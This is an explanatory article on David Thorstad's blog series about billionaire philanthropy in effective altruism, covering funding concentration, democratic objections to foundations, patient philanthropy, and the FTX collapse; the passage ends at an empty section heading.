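# David Thorstad's "Billionaire Philanthropy" Series and the Funding of Effective Altruism

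## What is the series, and whose money does it discuss?

"Billionaire philanthropy" is a series of blog posts by the philosopher David Thorstad. It is about the role that very rich donors play, and should play, in effective altruism and in democratic societies. Thorstad published the first post in December 2022 and the seventh on 14 November 2024, on a blog now called Reflective Altruism.

Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible with money and careers. Its supporters pay for malaria nets, animal welfare campaigns and, increasingly, work on the far future. They justify the far-future work by longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Jacob Haimes, Thorstad distinguished a mild version, which holds that the long-term future is one important priority,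 from a strong version, which holds that it is by far the most important thing to work on now. Thorstad mostly argues against the strong version.

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems. Longtermists fund it mainly to lower existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Money spent on AI safety can't also buy malaria nets, so it matters a good deal who decides how to spend it.

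### Thorstad and the blog

Thorstad has a doctorate in philosophy from Harvard and works partly on bounded rationality, the study of what is rational for agents with limited time and brainpower. *David Thorstad CV* lists a fellowship at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute from July 2020 to August 2023, when he became an assistant professor at Vanderbilt University. The institute did academic research on how to do good most effectively. His job there involved longtermism, a subject he told Haimes he got into "mostly" because it was a job.

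Thorstad's ethical views are close to those of the people he criticises. In *Blog update*, Thorstad (2023) accepts or sympathises with consequentialism (results make acts right or wrong), totalism (the value of an outcome is the total welfare in it) and the maximisation of expected value (weighing each possible result by its probability). The list even includes fanaticism, the view that a tiny chance of an enormous good can be better than a modest good that is certain. He doubts longtermism and the claim that humanity now faces high levels of existential risk. In his review of a well-known report by Joseph Carlsmith on power-seeking AI, he put the danger at 0.00002%, a figure so low that a commenter on the forum LessWrong mocked it.

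It is easy to confuse the complaint that a few rich donors have too much say over what the movement does with the complaint that they have used that say to fund the wrong things. Much of the series is about the first complaint, and someone who thinks the risks from AI are high can accept it while rejecting the second.

In *New blog*, Thorstad (2022) discloses several ties to effective altruism. He had worked for years at the Global Priorities Institute, organised almost a dozen workshops, spoken at effective altruism conferences and won prizes for posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site. He had also consulted for Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker whose main funders are Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. The consulting is the tie most relevant to the series, because Moskovitz and Tuna are two of the donors under discussion. Any bias from this work would probably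 favour them, but the series leans against them.

However, Thorstad keeps some distance from effective altruism. When a reader wanted every post copied to the Forum, he replied, "I'm not an effective altruist", and said he did not want to answer to that readership alone. He first called the blog Ineffective Altruism, but dropped the name within five months because it "hit much harder" than he had intended and misled readers about how serious the content was.

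### The seven parts

In May 2023, Thorstad described Parts 1 to 5 and had drafts of two more. The table gives the most precise dates his announcements support.

| Part | Date | Subject | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | December 2022 | Introduction | What role do billionaire donors have in effective altruism and in a democracy, and what role should they have? |
| 2 | By 14 May 2023 | Democracy | Why do billionaire philanthropy and democracy sit uneasily together? |
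| 3 | By 14 May 2023 | Patient philanthropy | Should donors hold money for a very long time, so that it grows into billionaire-sized foundations? |
| 4 | By 14 May 2023 | Motives | Why do billionaires give? |
| 5 | By 14 May 2023 | Sources of wealth | Does the way a donor made a fortune put moral constraints on the giving? |
| 6 | After 14 May 2023 | Wasteful spending (planned subject) | When does spending within the movement become waste? |
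| 7 | 14 November 2024 | Donor discretion | How much freedom should wealthy donors have to set philanthropic priorities? |

Part 6 is probably about wasteful spending, but this is uncertain because Thorstad called both the number and the subject tentative in May 2023. The post on donor discretion came out eighteen months later as Part 7, as planned, so the one on wasteful spending probably kept its number too. Jacobine (2024), in *Billionaire philanthropy (Part 7)*, shared the seventh post on the Forum with Thorstad's summary, which he ends by promising to say more about donor discretion in the next post.

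Part 1 set out a numbered list of questions for the series. A Forum commenter, Ramiro, cited the sixth as "Permissible donor influence". The others have to be inferred from Thorstad's remarks at the time. In May 2023 he gave the themes of the series as what drives billionaire philanthropists, how governments tax and regulate them, and what influence a democratic society should allow them. In the comments under his launch post, he also raised donor discretion, the obligations that come with particular sources of wealth, and the movement's part in the rise of Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Most of the other questions were therefore probably about motives, taxation and regulation, sources of wealth, and discretion. Thorstad also wanted reform, and another commenter, Jason, quoted him on rewriting the rules so that donors use their influence fairly and effectively,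 without disempowering ordinary citizens.

Jason doubted that any of this was specific to effective altruism. He argued that complaints about billionaire donors apply to such donors generally, and that Bankman-Fried's failings as a philanthropist would teach little unless they revealed something fairly basic about the movement's ideas or community. Thorstad conceded much of this, replying that the worries go back at least to the Rockefeller Foundation, which the US Congress refused to establish.

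Thorstad's case for a separate treatment was partly historical. In its early days the movement had little money, and it encouraged members to "earn to give" by taking well-paid jobs and donating what they could. Once billionaires began donating, there was much less need for this. A movement officially committed to funding whatever does the most good now depended, in practice, on the wishes of its leaders and a few large donors. Thorstad added that the movement could hardly treat Bankman-Fried's wealth as a windfall from outside, because effective altruists had helped to make him a billionaire. Jason was not persuaded that this second point held a general lesson, and suspected that a few people had misjudged one man's character. The historical point is stronger because it requires only that the movement's funding came to depend on a few fortunes.

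### From donor to recipient

Moskovitz made his money as a co-founder of Facebook. He and his wife, Tuna, give through their foundation, Good Ventures. Tuna also co-founded Open Philanthropy, whose staff find and assess projects and recommend grants. Good Ventures funds most of the grants they recommend. Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving in 2025, under its chief executive Alexander Berger, but the old name appears in most of the debate about the series.

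The final recipient of the money is often a charity or a research group. The philosophy magazine The Philosopher gives the much-disputed example of Effective Ventures, a charity at the centre of the movement, which bought Wytham Abbey in Oxfordshire with a £17 million grant from Open Philanthropy.

The FTX Future Fund, a longtermist grantmaker, got its money more directly, from Bankman-Fried's FTX companies, and ended when they collapsed in November 2022. According to Thorstad, FTX's philanthropists had definite views about what deserved funding and used their wealth to push those views on the effective altruism community.

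Some chains have an extra link, a regranting organisation, which takes in money from donors and lets other people decide where to pass it on. Manifund, a website where charitable projects seek funding, runs a programme of this kind, and it has also paid for Thorstad's blog. Thorstad, in *Reflective Altruism*, asked there for $1,000 to cover two years of web hosting, Twitter fees and text-to-speech software. Within twelve hours Manifund's Austin Chen had offered $2,000. Chen disagreed with Thorstad about Wytham Abbey but thought that the blog helped to keep the movement honest. Chen then wondered whether the larger sum had been hasty, "perhaps due to mentally benchmarking against larger grants". Thorstad took no salary from the money and reported no other funding for the blog. (A Templeton Foundation project funded unrelated research.)

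The sums are tiny, but the episode is a fair example of the discretion held by people who work for donors or advise them. The budget doubled because of one person's view of what counts as a small grant. Donors decide how much money there is and broadly what it is for, but the people they employ or trust make many of the specific choices. The phrase "what the donors want" is used for both kinds of decision.

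### How concentrated the funding is

Figures for any one channel of funding are firmer than those for the movement as a whole. One such channel is GiveWell, a charity evaluator that recommends global health programmes. Citing GiveWell's report for 2021, Jason noted that Moskovitz gave more through its recommendations that year than all other donors combined. Another 18 donors gave about half of the remainder, at roughly $7 million each. That implies that donors other than Moskovitz gave about $250 million in total, and that he gave more than that. So even in the part of the movement with the widest public appeal, 19 donors gave at least three quarters of the money.

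GiveWell's numbers are of little use for understanding FTX, whose Future Fund gave to longtermist work. The best guide to who funded that work before November 2022 is a list of the movement's billionaires. The Forum post *How many EA billionaires five years from now?* counted five or six in 2022: Moskovitz, Bankman-Fried, Gary Wang of FTX, Jaan Tallinn of Skype, one anonymous donor and, on a generous count, Tuna. Bankman-Fried and Wang, who both made their wealth from FTX, were the only ones the post could identify as effective altruists before they became billionaires. This gives some support to Thorstad's claim that the movement helped create its own donors.

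Ramiro pointed out that Bankman-Fried's arrival had made effective altruism's funding look less concentrated, since a movement that had relied mostly on Open Philanthropy could now rely on FTX as well. But its funding was still not spread across enough donors to absorb the loss of one. Within weeks of FTX's collapse, Ramiro was describing a movement short of money, right after it had made large plans in the belief that it had more than it could spend.

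By Part 7, in November 2024, Thorstad was naming Tuna and Moskovitz as the prominent donors of the day. Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker they fund, has kept growing since. A 2026 BusinessDay column, *The money is changing. Africa's institutions should be ready for it*, reports from an interview with Berger that Coefficient Giving passed $1 billion in annual giving in 2025. It expected to grow by half in both 2026 and 2027, which would bring annual giving to about $2.25 billion.

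Coefficient also directs some money from other donors, so not all of its billion comes from Moskovitz and Tuna. Nor does its total show what share of the whole movement's funding it provides. For one field, AI safety, Haimes recently estimated that Open Philanthropy supplied about $136 million of some $180 million in 2024, or three quarters.

### Pledged, committed and paid

Much larger figures than these circulate, but most of them refer to money that no charity has received. Before FTX failed, a common estimate of the capital committed to effective altruism was $46 billion. "Committed" meant the current value of fortunes whose owners intended to give them away. The total included Bankman-Fried's net worth, so it changed daily with the crypto markets, and his share vanished before any charity could use it.

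Founders Pledge asks entrepreneurs to give away part of what they earn when they sell their companies or shares. The Forum post *Are billionaire philanthropists effective in their altruism?* reports $10.8 billion in such pledges and $1.5 billion paid out, or about a seventh. The pledge is legally binding, but an entrepreneur who never sells owes nothing. The Giving Pledge, founded by Bill Gates and Warren Buffett, asks very rich people to give away at least half of their wealth. It has around 240 signatories but no means of enforcement, and it does not disclose whether they have followed through. According to the same post, only four of the world's roughly 3,000 billionaires have publicly committed to giving on effective altruist principles.

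Grantmakers can also approve a grant well before they transfer the money, and a recipient may hire staff because of the approval. A fall in the donor's fortune then hurts people who thought their funding was settled. The same caution applies to the new AI fortunes. Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* (2026) estimates them at perhaps $400 billion in philanthropic assets, nearly all of which depends on the valuations of OpenAI and Anthropic.

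## Are very large and long-lasting foundations compatible with democracy?

The main worry in Part 2 is that a very large gift is an exercise of power. Someone who pays for a city's school reforms, or for most of the research on a disease, makes a decision that affects many people who can't vote the donor out. If the donor gets tax relief on the gift, those people also pay part of its cost.

Thorstad points out that some nineteenth-century governments distrusted the very rich enough to restrict the creation of foundations, and he warns that a foundation with no end date can build up power for decades. The distrust lasted into the twentieth century. When John D. Rockefeller asked the US Congress to charter his foundation, his representatives accepted a 100-year limit on its life, according to Capital Research Center's *Some past proposed specific time limits on tax benefits for private foundations*.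 Congress refused anyway, and Rockefeller got a charter from New York State in 1913.

### Power without a vote

The best-known academic version of the argument is by Rob Reich, a political scientist at Stanford. In *Just Giving* (2018), he describes big philanthropy as a way of turning private wealth into influence over public affairs, and objects that this influence is largely unaccountable and often perpetual. He told Carver, in *State-Sponsored Empire Building*, that large gifts and foundations are the forms of giving "most problematic for a democracy". Carver's example was Michael Bloomberg, who gave away more than $3 billion in the year he prepared his presidential campaign. More than 50 people then moved from his philanthropic staff to the campaign.

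Most donors never run for office, and their influence is harder to see. The Conversation's *Philanthropists seeking to fix big problems must tread carefully* quotes a Gates Foundation official on school reform. The official told the policy scholar Megan Tompkins-Stange that the foundation had "enormous power to sway the public conversations" about teaching and standards, and could use it "without real robust debate". A foundation that backs a failed school reform can move on to something else, while a politician who backed one might lose the next election.

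### What one gift costs the public

Americans have been able to deduct charitable gifts from taxable income since 1917. A billionaire who gives a private foundation shares that have risen in value also avoids capital gains tax on them and keeps effective control of the assets (Third Bit, 2026).

Suppose a company founder gives her foundation $10 million in shares that cost her almost nothing. At about the top US federal rates in 2026, the deduction saves her 35% of the gift, or $3.5 million. She also avoids the 23.8% capital gains tax, or $2.38 million, that she would have paid if she had sold the shares. She gets to direct all $10 million, and the gift costs her $4.12 million compared with selling the shares and keeping the proceeds. The Treasury loses the other $5.88 million in tax.

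This is near the upper limit of the subsidy. If she would otherwise have kept the stock until she died, US law would have eliminated the taxable gain for her heirs, so the gift costs the public only the $3.5 million. The law also caps the deduction at a percentage of the donor's income, and a founder whose wealth is all in unsold stock may have little income to deduct from. So the public could be funding more than half of a billionaire's gift or almost none of it.

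Donors would get at least as much tax relief for giving directly to a malaria charity, so the subsidy alone is not an argument against foundations. Foundations pose a special problem because the donor gets the deduction now, but the foundation may not spend the money for decades. *The Quick (Spending) and the Dead*, an essay in the *Vanderbilt Law Review*, objects that the taxpayers who bear the cost may not be the people who benefit, and that the subsidies become more valuable the longer a charity leaves its assets unspent.

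The relief is also unequal. Someone who pays tax at 12% saves at most $12 by giving away $100, whereas the founder saves $35 before counting capital gains. The philosopher Ryan Pevnick has suggested replacing the tax relief with vouchers of equal value for every citizen, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philanthropy* (2024). This would keep public support for private giving without giving rich donors a larger share of it.

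### Paternalism and dependence

The political theorist Emma Saunders-Hastings has an objection that no tax reform would resolve. In an interview with Wisehart (2022), in *Philanthropy and Democracy*, she said that even when a gift moves money in a desirable direction, the relationship it creates can be a concern. On one view of democracy, citizens should be able to deal with each other as equals, and giving can put some people under the informal control of others.

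Saunders-Hastings therefore defends a presumption against paternalistic giving, meaning giving that disrespects the recipients' judgement. In later work with Reich, she describes paternalism as putting oneself in a position of lasting authority over other adults and deciding on their behalf. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that paternalism can still be wrong even if the recipients consent and end up better off. Saunders-Hastings and Reich want foundations to give the people affected more say, partly because those people know local conditions and partly because they are owed respect.

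A large enough benefit can outweigh this objection. A charity that hands out malaria nets instead of cash makes a choice that the recipients could have made themselves. But if the nets save many more lives, most recipients would probably forgive the insult. The objection is stronger when a research group must please the same funder every year. Its members may agree to each grant and still find that, over time, the funder has decided what they work on.

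### Reich's conditional defence

Reich does not want to abolish foundations, but he defends them for a different reason than he defends giving by ordinary people. His case for ordinary giving is pluralism, by which he means that small gifts from many people spread out the power to decide which public goods exist. If the government alone paid for the arts, education and science, officials or a majority of voters would decide what was worth funding. Many small donors can support projects that the majority doesn't care for.

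Reich can't defend a few enormous foundations by arguing that they spread power out, so he relies on an argument he calls "discovery". Politicians want results before the next election and companies want profits, so both are reluctant to pay for an experiment that might take thirty years and fail. A foundation can wait and take these risks because it lacks the accountability they have, though that lack of accountability also makes foundations suspect.

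This defence fits early research on a neglected problem quite well, but it gives no special reason for a foundation to spend decades on a programme already known to work. There may be other good reasons to do so, such as the lives saved. The defence also seems to require that the public can eventually take up the results or reject them, since otherwise the foundation is just governing a small area for a long time.

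A long experiment also doesn't require a permanent foundation. John Stuart Mill opposed perpetual endowments because they let the dead rule the living, and preferred endowments with a time limit. McKey (2025), in *A New Age of Trillionaire Philanthropy Is Coming*, reports that Bill Gates will close his foundation by 2045, after spending $200 billion over two decades. That is about $10 billion a year, so the deadline ends Gates's influence sooner but makes it larger in the meantime.

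### Scott Alexander's defence

The best-known defence of big donors among effective altruists is Scott Alexander's Slate Star Codex post *Against Against Billionaire Philanthropy* (2019). He grants that the growing power of the very rich is a reasonable concern, but expects the campaign against their giving to damage charity far more than it damages billionaires. A LessWrong reply, *Response To (SlateStarCodex): Against Against Billionaire Philanthropy*, agrees that there will be less giving if people criticise it rather than praise it. Jason, the Forum commenter who questioned Thorstad's launch post, similarly feared that reforms that put donors off might lead them to buy "a mega-yacht and a professional sports team instead".

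Alexander also argues that private giving is tiny compared with government budgets. According to one 2025 comparison, the US federal government spent almost $7 trillion while the country's top 50 donors gave $16 billion, a ratio of more than 400 to 1. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks philanthropists are taking over the American state.

Comparing foundation spending with government spending doesn't answer a worry about control of a small field. Open Philanthropy's estimated $136 million for AI safety in 2024 was about 0.002% of federal spending, but it was three quarters of the field's funding. A large federal budget does little for a researcher who loses Open Philanthropy's support. Some republican political philosophers, who understand freedom as not being at another's mercy, hold that competition among philanthropists limits their power because recipients can go elsewhere. On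 that view, a funder's power depends on how many other funders a recipient could turn to.

Alexander's point still partly holds, however. The sums are so small that a government could easily outspend the donors if voters wanted it to. In that sense the donors haven't overruled anyone, and without them the field would have had less money. So their control of a small field isn't a defeat for voters. The people with reason to complain are mainly those who work in the field and depend on one funder.

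The other half of the defence is that donors may spend money better than governments would. Jason rightly asked Thorstad to judge a tax on philanthropy by what governments would probably do with the revenue, rather than by the programmes he would most like them to fund. US voters would probably not spend the money on malaria nets. The people who need the nets can't vote in US elections, so moving the decision from a donor to Congress would give them no more say than they have now.

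The Forum post *High stakes instrumentalism and billionaire philanthropy* generalizes this argument. It argues that almost all mainstream political philosophers allow undemocratic procedures where these prevent very serious mistakes, and that billionaire philanthropy could qualify. A commenter replied that there are options in between. For instance, the law could require a fund to spend on global health and leave the choices within global health to a democratic process. The reply is good in principle, but such a law would need a legislature willing to limit its own choices for the benefit of foreigners.

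The journalist Matt Yglesias thought that both sides were discussing the wrong gifts. He cited research by Page, Seawright and Lacombe, who found that most billionaires avoid publicity and mostly give to right-wing causes such as lower taxes and government spending. Alexander reprinted his comment in Slate Star Codex's *Highlights From The Comments On Billionaire Philanthropy*. If Yglesias is right, defending billionaire philanthropy by pointing to malaria nets works only for a small and unusual group of donors. That group includes the main funders of effective altruism, so the defence is still relevant to Thorstad's subject.

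Critics and defenders also disagree about who has the burden of proof. In the comments on Part 7 that Jacobine shared, Jason argued that the surprising claim is that Moskovitz, Tuna and their staff should have so much influence over a movement, and said he had seen no serious evidence for it. Alexander starts with the good that the gifts do and asks critics to show that their remedy wouldn't destroy it. Both demands seem fair, because a donor can do a great deal of good and still have more discretion than anyone has justified.

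### The case for waiting

Part 3 discusses patient philanthropy, which means investing charitable money for decades or centuries so that a larger sum can go to good causes later. Its leading advocate is the economist Philip Trammell, who worked at the Global Priorities Institute, as Thorstad did. 80,000 Hours' *Phil Trammell on how becoming a ‘patient philanthropist’ might allow you to do far more good* introduces the idea with the example of $1,000 invested at 5% a year, which grows to roughly $125,000 in one century and $17 million in two.

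Compound interest alone doesn't make the case, because an extra dollar does less good as the world gets richer. Trammell's argument depends on people differing in how impatient they are. Economists often write the return on savings as *r* = *δ* + *ηg*. Here *δ* is impatience, the yearly rate at which people discount welfare merely because it comes later, *g* is the growth rate of their consumption, and *η* measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to them as they get richer.

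Suppose that *r* is 5%, *g* is 2% and *η* is 1.5. An invested dollar grows by 5% a year, while the good that a dollar can do falls by about 3% a year. The remaining 2% compensates impatient people for waiting. A philanthropist who cares equally about welfare at all times doesn't need that compensation but earns it anyway. Impatient donors and governments also spend most of their money early, which leaves later needs underfunded by the patient donor's standards. The patient donor should therefore save until patient donors' money makes up a large share of the total.

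How long a patient funder should wait before spending depends on the cause. In the Forum discussion of *The case for ignoring the world's current problems*, Trammell considered a narrow cause with two funders of equal size, one perfectly patient and the other about as impatient as most people. He thought the patient one should start spending after about fifty years. For a donor who wants to raise human consumption in general, he suggested something like a thousand years, by which time the fund would own a big fraction of global wealth. He added that such a fund would probably never reach that point, even if waiting was still the best policy in expectation.

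The risk that the money never reaches its intended use greatly affects the results. The table shows a $10 million fund growing at 5% a year, after inflation, for 100 years. The last column adjusts for the 3% yearly fall in what a dollar can achieve. All figures are illustrations, not forecasts.

| Yearly chance that the fund fails | Expected value after 100 years | Equivalent sum spent today |
|---|---|---|
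| None | $1.3 billion | $68 million |
| 2% | $174 million | $9 million |
| 4.5% | $13 million | $0.7 million |

With a 2% yearly risk, the fund has only a 13% chance of lasting the century. Its expected value is still more than 17 times the original gift, but it would do slightly less good than spending the $10 million now, because the 2% risk cancels the 2% reward for patience.

The last row corresponds to an estimate that 99% of organisations die within a century. Writers on LessWrong have argued over how far this applies to charities, in *Perhaps the many failed philanthropies were not meant to be permanent?* One side points to waqfs, the perpetual charities of the Islamic world, very few of which survive. The other replies that many of the charities that failed may not have been meant to last. Nobody knows the right figure for a modern fund designed to last, but the case for waiting a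 century can depend on a difference of one or two percentage points.

### Trammell and the critics

In *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, Bouchard (2025) objects that the poor would rather have the money now. If poor people were given $10 billion and invested it at 7%, they would have $8.68 trillion after a century. That is the same amount a foundation would have had if it had invested the money for them, and they would have controlled it throughout. If they spent it on food or housing instead, that would presumably be because they needed those things more.

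Bouchard also argues that saving a life may become much more expensive. At $5,500 per life, $10 billion saves about 1.8 million lives today. If poor countries become as rich as the United States is now, saving a life there might cost $7.5 million, and the $8.68 trillion would save fewer than 1.2 million. Bouchard admits that this result depends heavily on how fast those countries grow.

Trammell replied that neither argument addresses his own. He wrote that a donor should do what is best for people and their descendants, which means being more patient than those people would prefer. He also said that his case allows for some yearly risk of confiscation and doesn't depend on 100 years being the right length of time to wait. It implies only that there is probably some later date when giving would do more good than giving now.

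This is a better answer to the arithmetic than to the democratic objection. A funder who is more patient than the recipients would like overrides their judgement about their own needs, which is the kind of thing Saunders-Hastings warns against. Trammell's best defence is that descendants have interests too and can't speak for themselves. But he conceded in the earlier discussion that patient philanthropy is a bad idea if our duties to future generations are weak enough, or if it is right to care less about welfare because it comes later.

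Some people who accept his ethics still want to spend now. In *Being specific about empirical beliefs that push for more patience*, Tristan Cook agrees that saving more could be right in principle, but thinks effective altruists should currently save less, mainly because he expects artificial general intelligence this century. A fund that plans to start spending in 2126 would miss the period when he thinks money matters most.

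### Is patient philanthropy illegal?

Bouchard also reports that Thorstad says patient philanthropy is illegal in most Western democracies. If Thorstad does claim this in Part 3, the claim is too strong, at least for the United States.

English-speaking countries have long had a Rule Against Perpetuities, which limits how long the dead can control property. Charities are largely exempt, which is why Rockefeller's and Carnegie's foundations still exist. *The Lurking Rule Against Accumulations of Income* (Sitkoff 2004) describes a less famous rule, about 200 years old, that limits how long a trust's founder can make the trustee save income instead of paying it out. In England and Wales, a 2009 statute generally limits such saving by charitable trusts to 21 years. The statute applies to income, so a trust can still grow by holding shares that rise in value without paying dividends.

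US private foundations must pay out about 5% of their assets each year, a requirement that Mintz and Hagle discuss in their history of perpetual foundations. For the $10 million fund with 5% growth, the payout uses up the whole return, so the fund can last indefinitely but stays at about $10 million. If it earned 7%, it would still grow by about 2% a year, reaching about $72 million after a century.

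Donors who want to avoid the 5% payout requirement can use a donor-advised fund, which is an account at a public charity. The donor takes the tax deduction at once and recommends grants later. Federal law sets no minimum payout for each account, so the money can grow there for decades. A private foundation can also count a transfer to such an account towards its own required payout.

In some ways US law favours patience. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Immortality for Foundations Can Pose Big Challenges in Shifting Times* contrasts the present with the late nineteenth century, when a court gave Samuel Tilden's heirs a fortune he had left to charity. Today the tax code subsidises perpetual charities for many purposes. When a patient philanthropy fund appeared in 2021, *A New Fund Wants to Embrace “Patient Philanthropy”* (Rojc 2021) found the timing jarring in the middle of a pandemic, but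 also asked whether patience wasn't already the norm.

The law could change. Bouchard puts the chance that governments would ban patient philanthropy at about 100% if the funds grew as large as simple extrapolation implies. That number is a guess, but the reasoning behind it is hard to dismiss. Voters would have an excellent reason to confiscate a fund that was on its way to owning a big fraction of the world's wealth, so the fund's yearly risk of failure would probably rise as it grew.

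## Do a donor's motives, source of wealth and spending matter?

A philanthropic fund can also fail because the money was never the donor's to give, as happened with the FTX Future Fund. That makes the fund a good test case for Parts 4 to 6 of the series, on motives, sources of wealth and, probably, wasteful spending. Thorstad announced wasteful spending as a subject but gave no argument about it, so readers have to judge the best-known example of alleged waste, the purchase of Wytham Abbey, from what the buyers and other critics wrote.

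### The collapse of FTX

Bankman-Fried often told journalists that he had gone into finance, and later cryptocurrency, only to earn money to give away (Fortune, 2022). In June 2022 he signed the Giving Pledge. By November, the FTX Foundation and related nonprofits said they had donated $190 million, according to Fortune's *FTX bankruptcy puts charitable donations in doubt* (2022). The foundation's Future Fund had announced plans to give another $100 million and hoped to give up to $1 billion that year.

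FTX had lent customers' deposits to Alameda Research, a trading firm that Bankman-Fried also owned, and Alameda had lost much of the money. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Sam Bankman-Fried* cites a Financial Times report that FTX held less than $1 billion in liquid assets against $9 billion in liabilities. The Future Fund's staff resigned on 10 November 2022, and FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. A jury found Bankman-Fried guilty on all counts in November 2023, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison in March 2024.

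When the Future Fund's staff left, they warned that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of the grants it had committed to. Inside Philanthropy's *The Philanthropic Fallout from the Collapse of FTX and Sam Bankman-Fried* (2022) described grantees who didn't know if they would get their money. Even grantees who had already been paid could lose the money, because the people who run a bankrupt company can try to recover its past gifts to repay creditors. A firm that had sold FTX computers at a fair price could expect to keep the payment, but a charity that accepted a gift in good faith may still have to repay it, because it gave the donor nothing of equal value.

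Effective Ventures, the charity that bought Wytham Abbey, announced a settlement with FTX's bankruptcy estate in December 2023. It paid back about $27 million, which according to Oxford Clarion's *The life and death of Oxford’s ‘effective altruism’ dream* was all that FTX had given it. That article, which is hostile to the movement, argues that a charity with an income of £140 million in 2022 could afford this, and that losing donors' confidence hurt it far more. The charity's income was down to £12.1 million by the year to June 2025, according to Civil Society's *Historic manor house sold by crypto-backed charity for under £6m* (2026). However, Effective Ventures was turning its projects into independent organisations by then, so its income would probably have fallen anyway.

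The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, finished an inquiry into Effective Ventures in May 2024. It called the charity's finances a weak point and found that nobody had monitored its conflicts of interest with FTX, the Clarion reports. It also found that the trustees had tried to put things right as soon as they could. Effective Ventures now expects to close in 2026 or later.

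### Does it matter why a donor gives?

The Greek word behind "philanthropy" originally referred to the gods' love of humankind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Romans more often spoke of *beneficentia*, which is about the quality of the results. Effective altruists also tend to focus on results, since a malaria net protects a child equally well whether the donor wanted to help or to be admired.

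It is hard to find out why billionaires give. In their public letters, signatories of the Giving Pledge mostly write about gratitude and a wish to benefit society. A minority mention that a large inheritance might harm their children, that they enjoy giving, or that they have more money than they can use. These letters are better evidence of how donors want to be seen than of why they give. The size of a gift doesn't show the motive either, since someone with $1 billion could give away $900 million to improve their reputation and still have $100 million to live on.

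In Part 7, Thorstad suggests that donors and the people they support may be slow to accept criticism of the economic system because we "find it hard to think ill of the institutions that raised us up". He doesn't accuse effective altruists of greed. The philosopher Richard Chappell objected that this explains people's views without answering them. Some people oppose anti-capitalist reforms because they expect bad results, and he thinks critics should argue about the results before alleging bias. To show how easy such explanations are to invent, he made one up for Thorstad, in which a humanities professor with left-wing colleagues faces social pressure to think badly of billionaires.

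Jason replied that people often take conflicts of interest seriously without proof of bias. He thought this made the most sense where outsiders can't check the reasoning. He put billionaire philanthropy somewhere between chess, where anyone can judge a player by the moves, and politics, where a politician may vote based on classified information. This seems about right. A donor's likely bias is a good reason to ask the donor's staff to publish their argument, but a poor reason to reject an argument they have already published.

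The argument that a gift helps whatever its motive is stronger for money already spent than for money promised, because motives affect what a donor will do next. A donor who gives to be admired may lose interest in a useful programme that nobody notices, or stop giving when the press turns hostile. One remedy is to have professional staff choose the grants by a process that doesn't depend on the donor's desire for a good reputation. A Forum commenter defended Open Philanthropy on roughly these grounds.

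Good motives can be dangerous too. Bankman-Fried's wish to do as much good as possible, if sincere, may have made fraud more tempting, because he could tell himself that the proceeds would save lives. Moskovitz wrote after FTX collapsed that effective altruism had either encouraged the unethical behaviour or "provided convenient rationalization" for it. He left out the possibility that Bankman-Fried would have committed the same fraud without any philosophy.

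William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found the movement and advised the Future Fund, responded in *A personal statement on FTX*. He wrote that effective altruists had for years stressed honesty and respect for common-sense moral constraints, and that anyone who misused customers' money had abandoned the movement's principles. This is a fair account of what the movement officially taught, but it doesn't show how much weight people gave those constraints when they praised earning to give. The Forum post *To what extent and how did EA indirectly contribute to financial crime* called for a long reckoning with that question and argued that it had not yet happened.

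### When should a charity refuse or return money?

The simplest reason to return money is that it belongs to someone else. FTX customers' deposits were never Bankman-Fried's property, so a charity that still has some of them should give them back through the bankruptcy, however well it would have used them. The customers eventually did better than most people expected in 2022. A plan that a court approved in October 2024 entitled most of them to at least the dollar value of their accounts at the time of the bankruptcy, although the price of Bitcoin had more than tripled since the bankruptcy. Charities could not have known this when deciding whether to keep the money.

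This argument doesn't cover all of Bankman-Fried's donations. The Clarion reports that by 2014 he was donating half of his salary as a trader in New York, and that money was his own. The argument also doesn't apply to a fortune made from Facebook shares. No Facebook user owns any of the money in Good Ventures' accounts, even if Facebook has harmed its users and should compensate them.

Another worry is that the recipient becomes complicit. A charity that keeps taking money from a donor it knows is stealing gives the donor a reason to continue. Anyone who knew about the fraud at FTX should have refused its money for this reason, but the objection doesn't apply to grantees who didn't know. If the fortune was made lawfully, the question is whether taking the gift encourages more of what the critics object to. Moskovitz left Facebook in 2008, so a charity that takes his money today does very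 little to encourage the company.

Gifts can also launder a donor's reputation. Thorstad pointed out that effective altruists had helped to shape Bankman-Fried's public image after he became wealthy. This may have done real damage if people trusted FTX with their savings partly because its founder seemed generous. Bankman-Fried later harmed effective altruism's own reputation. Carleton University's *What can the philanthropic sector take from the downfall of Samuel Bankman-Fried* quotes the writer Erik Hoel, who speculated that if hardly anyone used the term "effective altruism" in ten years' time, Bankman-Fried would be the reason. Philanthropy Daily asked why anyone should take advice on giving from people who had missed an apparent fraud by someone close to them.

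The risk to a charity's reputation is a weaker objection to taking money made from Facebook, because neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving carries the company's name. A charity that is still worried can take the money without praising how the donor made it.

Depending on one donor is a problem even if there is nothing wrong with the source of the money. An organisation that gets most of its budget from one donor will find it hard to criticise that donor and may not survive if the money stops, as it did for FTX's grantees in November 2022. For Moskovitz's grantees, dependence is probably the most serious of these objections, but it is a reason to limit one donor's share of the budget and only rarely a reason to refuse the money.

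Thorstad also asked, in the comments under his launch post, whether some donors owe a particular kind of gift. He imagined cryptocurrency billionaires who had got rich in an industry that contributed a great deal to global warming, and asked whether they could refuse to pay for climate work because other causes are more important, or should undo their own harm first. Jason could see why donors might owe something to the people they had harmed, but not why they had to reduce the same harm if those people needed something else more. He also feared that the principle would favour relatively privileged Americans, who tend to live closer to the damage, over the global poor.

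Jason also asked a more practical question, which was what a charity should do about it. Suppose that charities refuse money from "Polluter Paul" until he has paid to clean up his pollution. Paul can give to an opera house instead, and children in Africa will die without the programmes he would have funded. This is a strong argument for taking lawful money from donors with bad records. It doesn't work for stolen money, because when a charity returns stolen deposits, the money helps people get their savings back rather than going to an opera house.

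### What could grantees have known?

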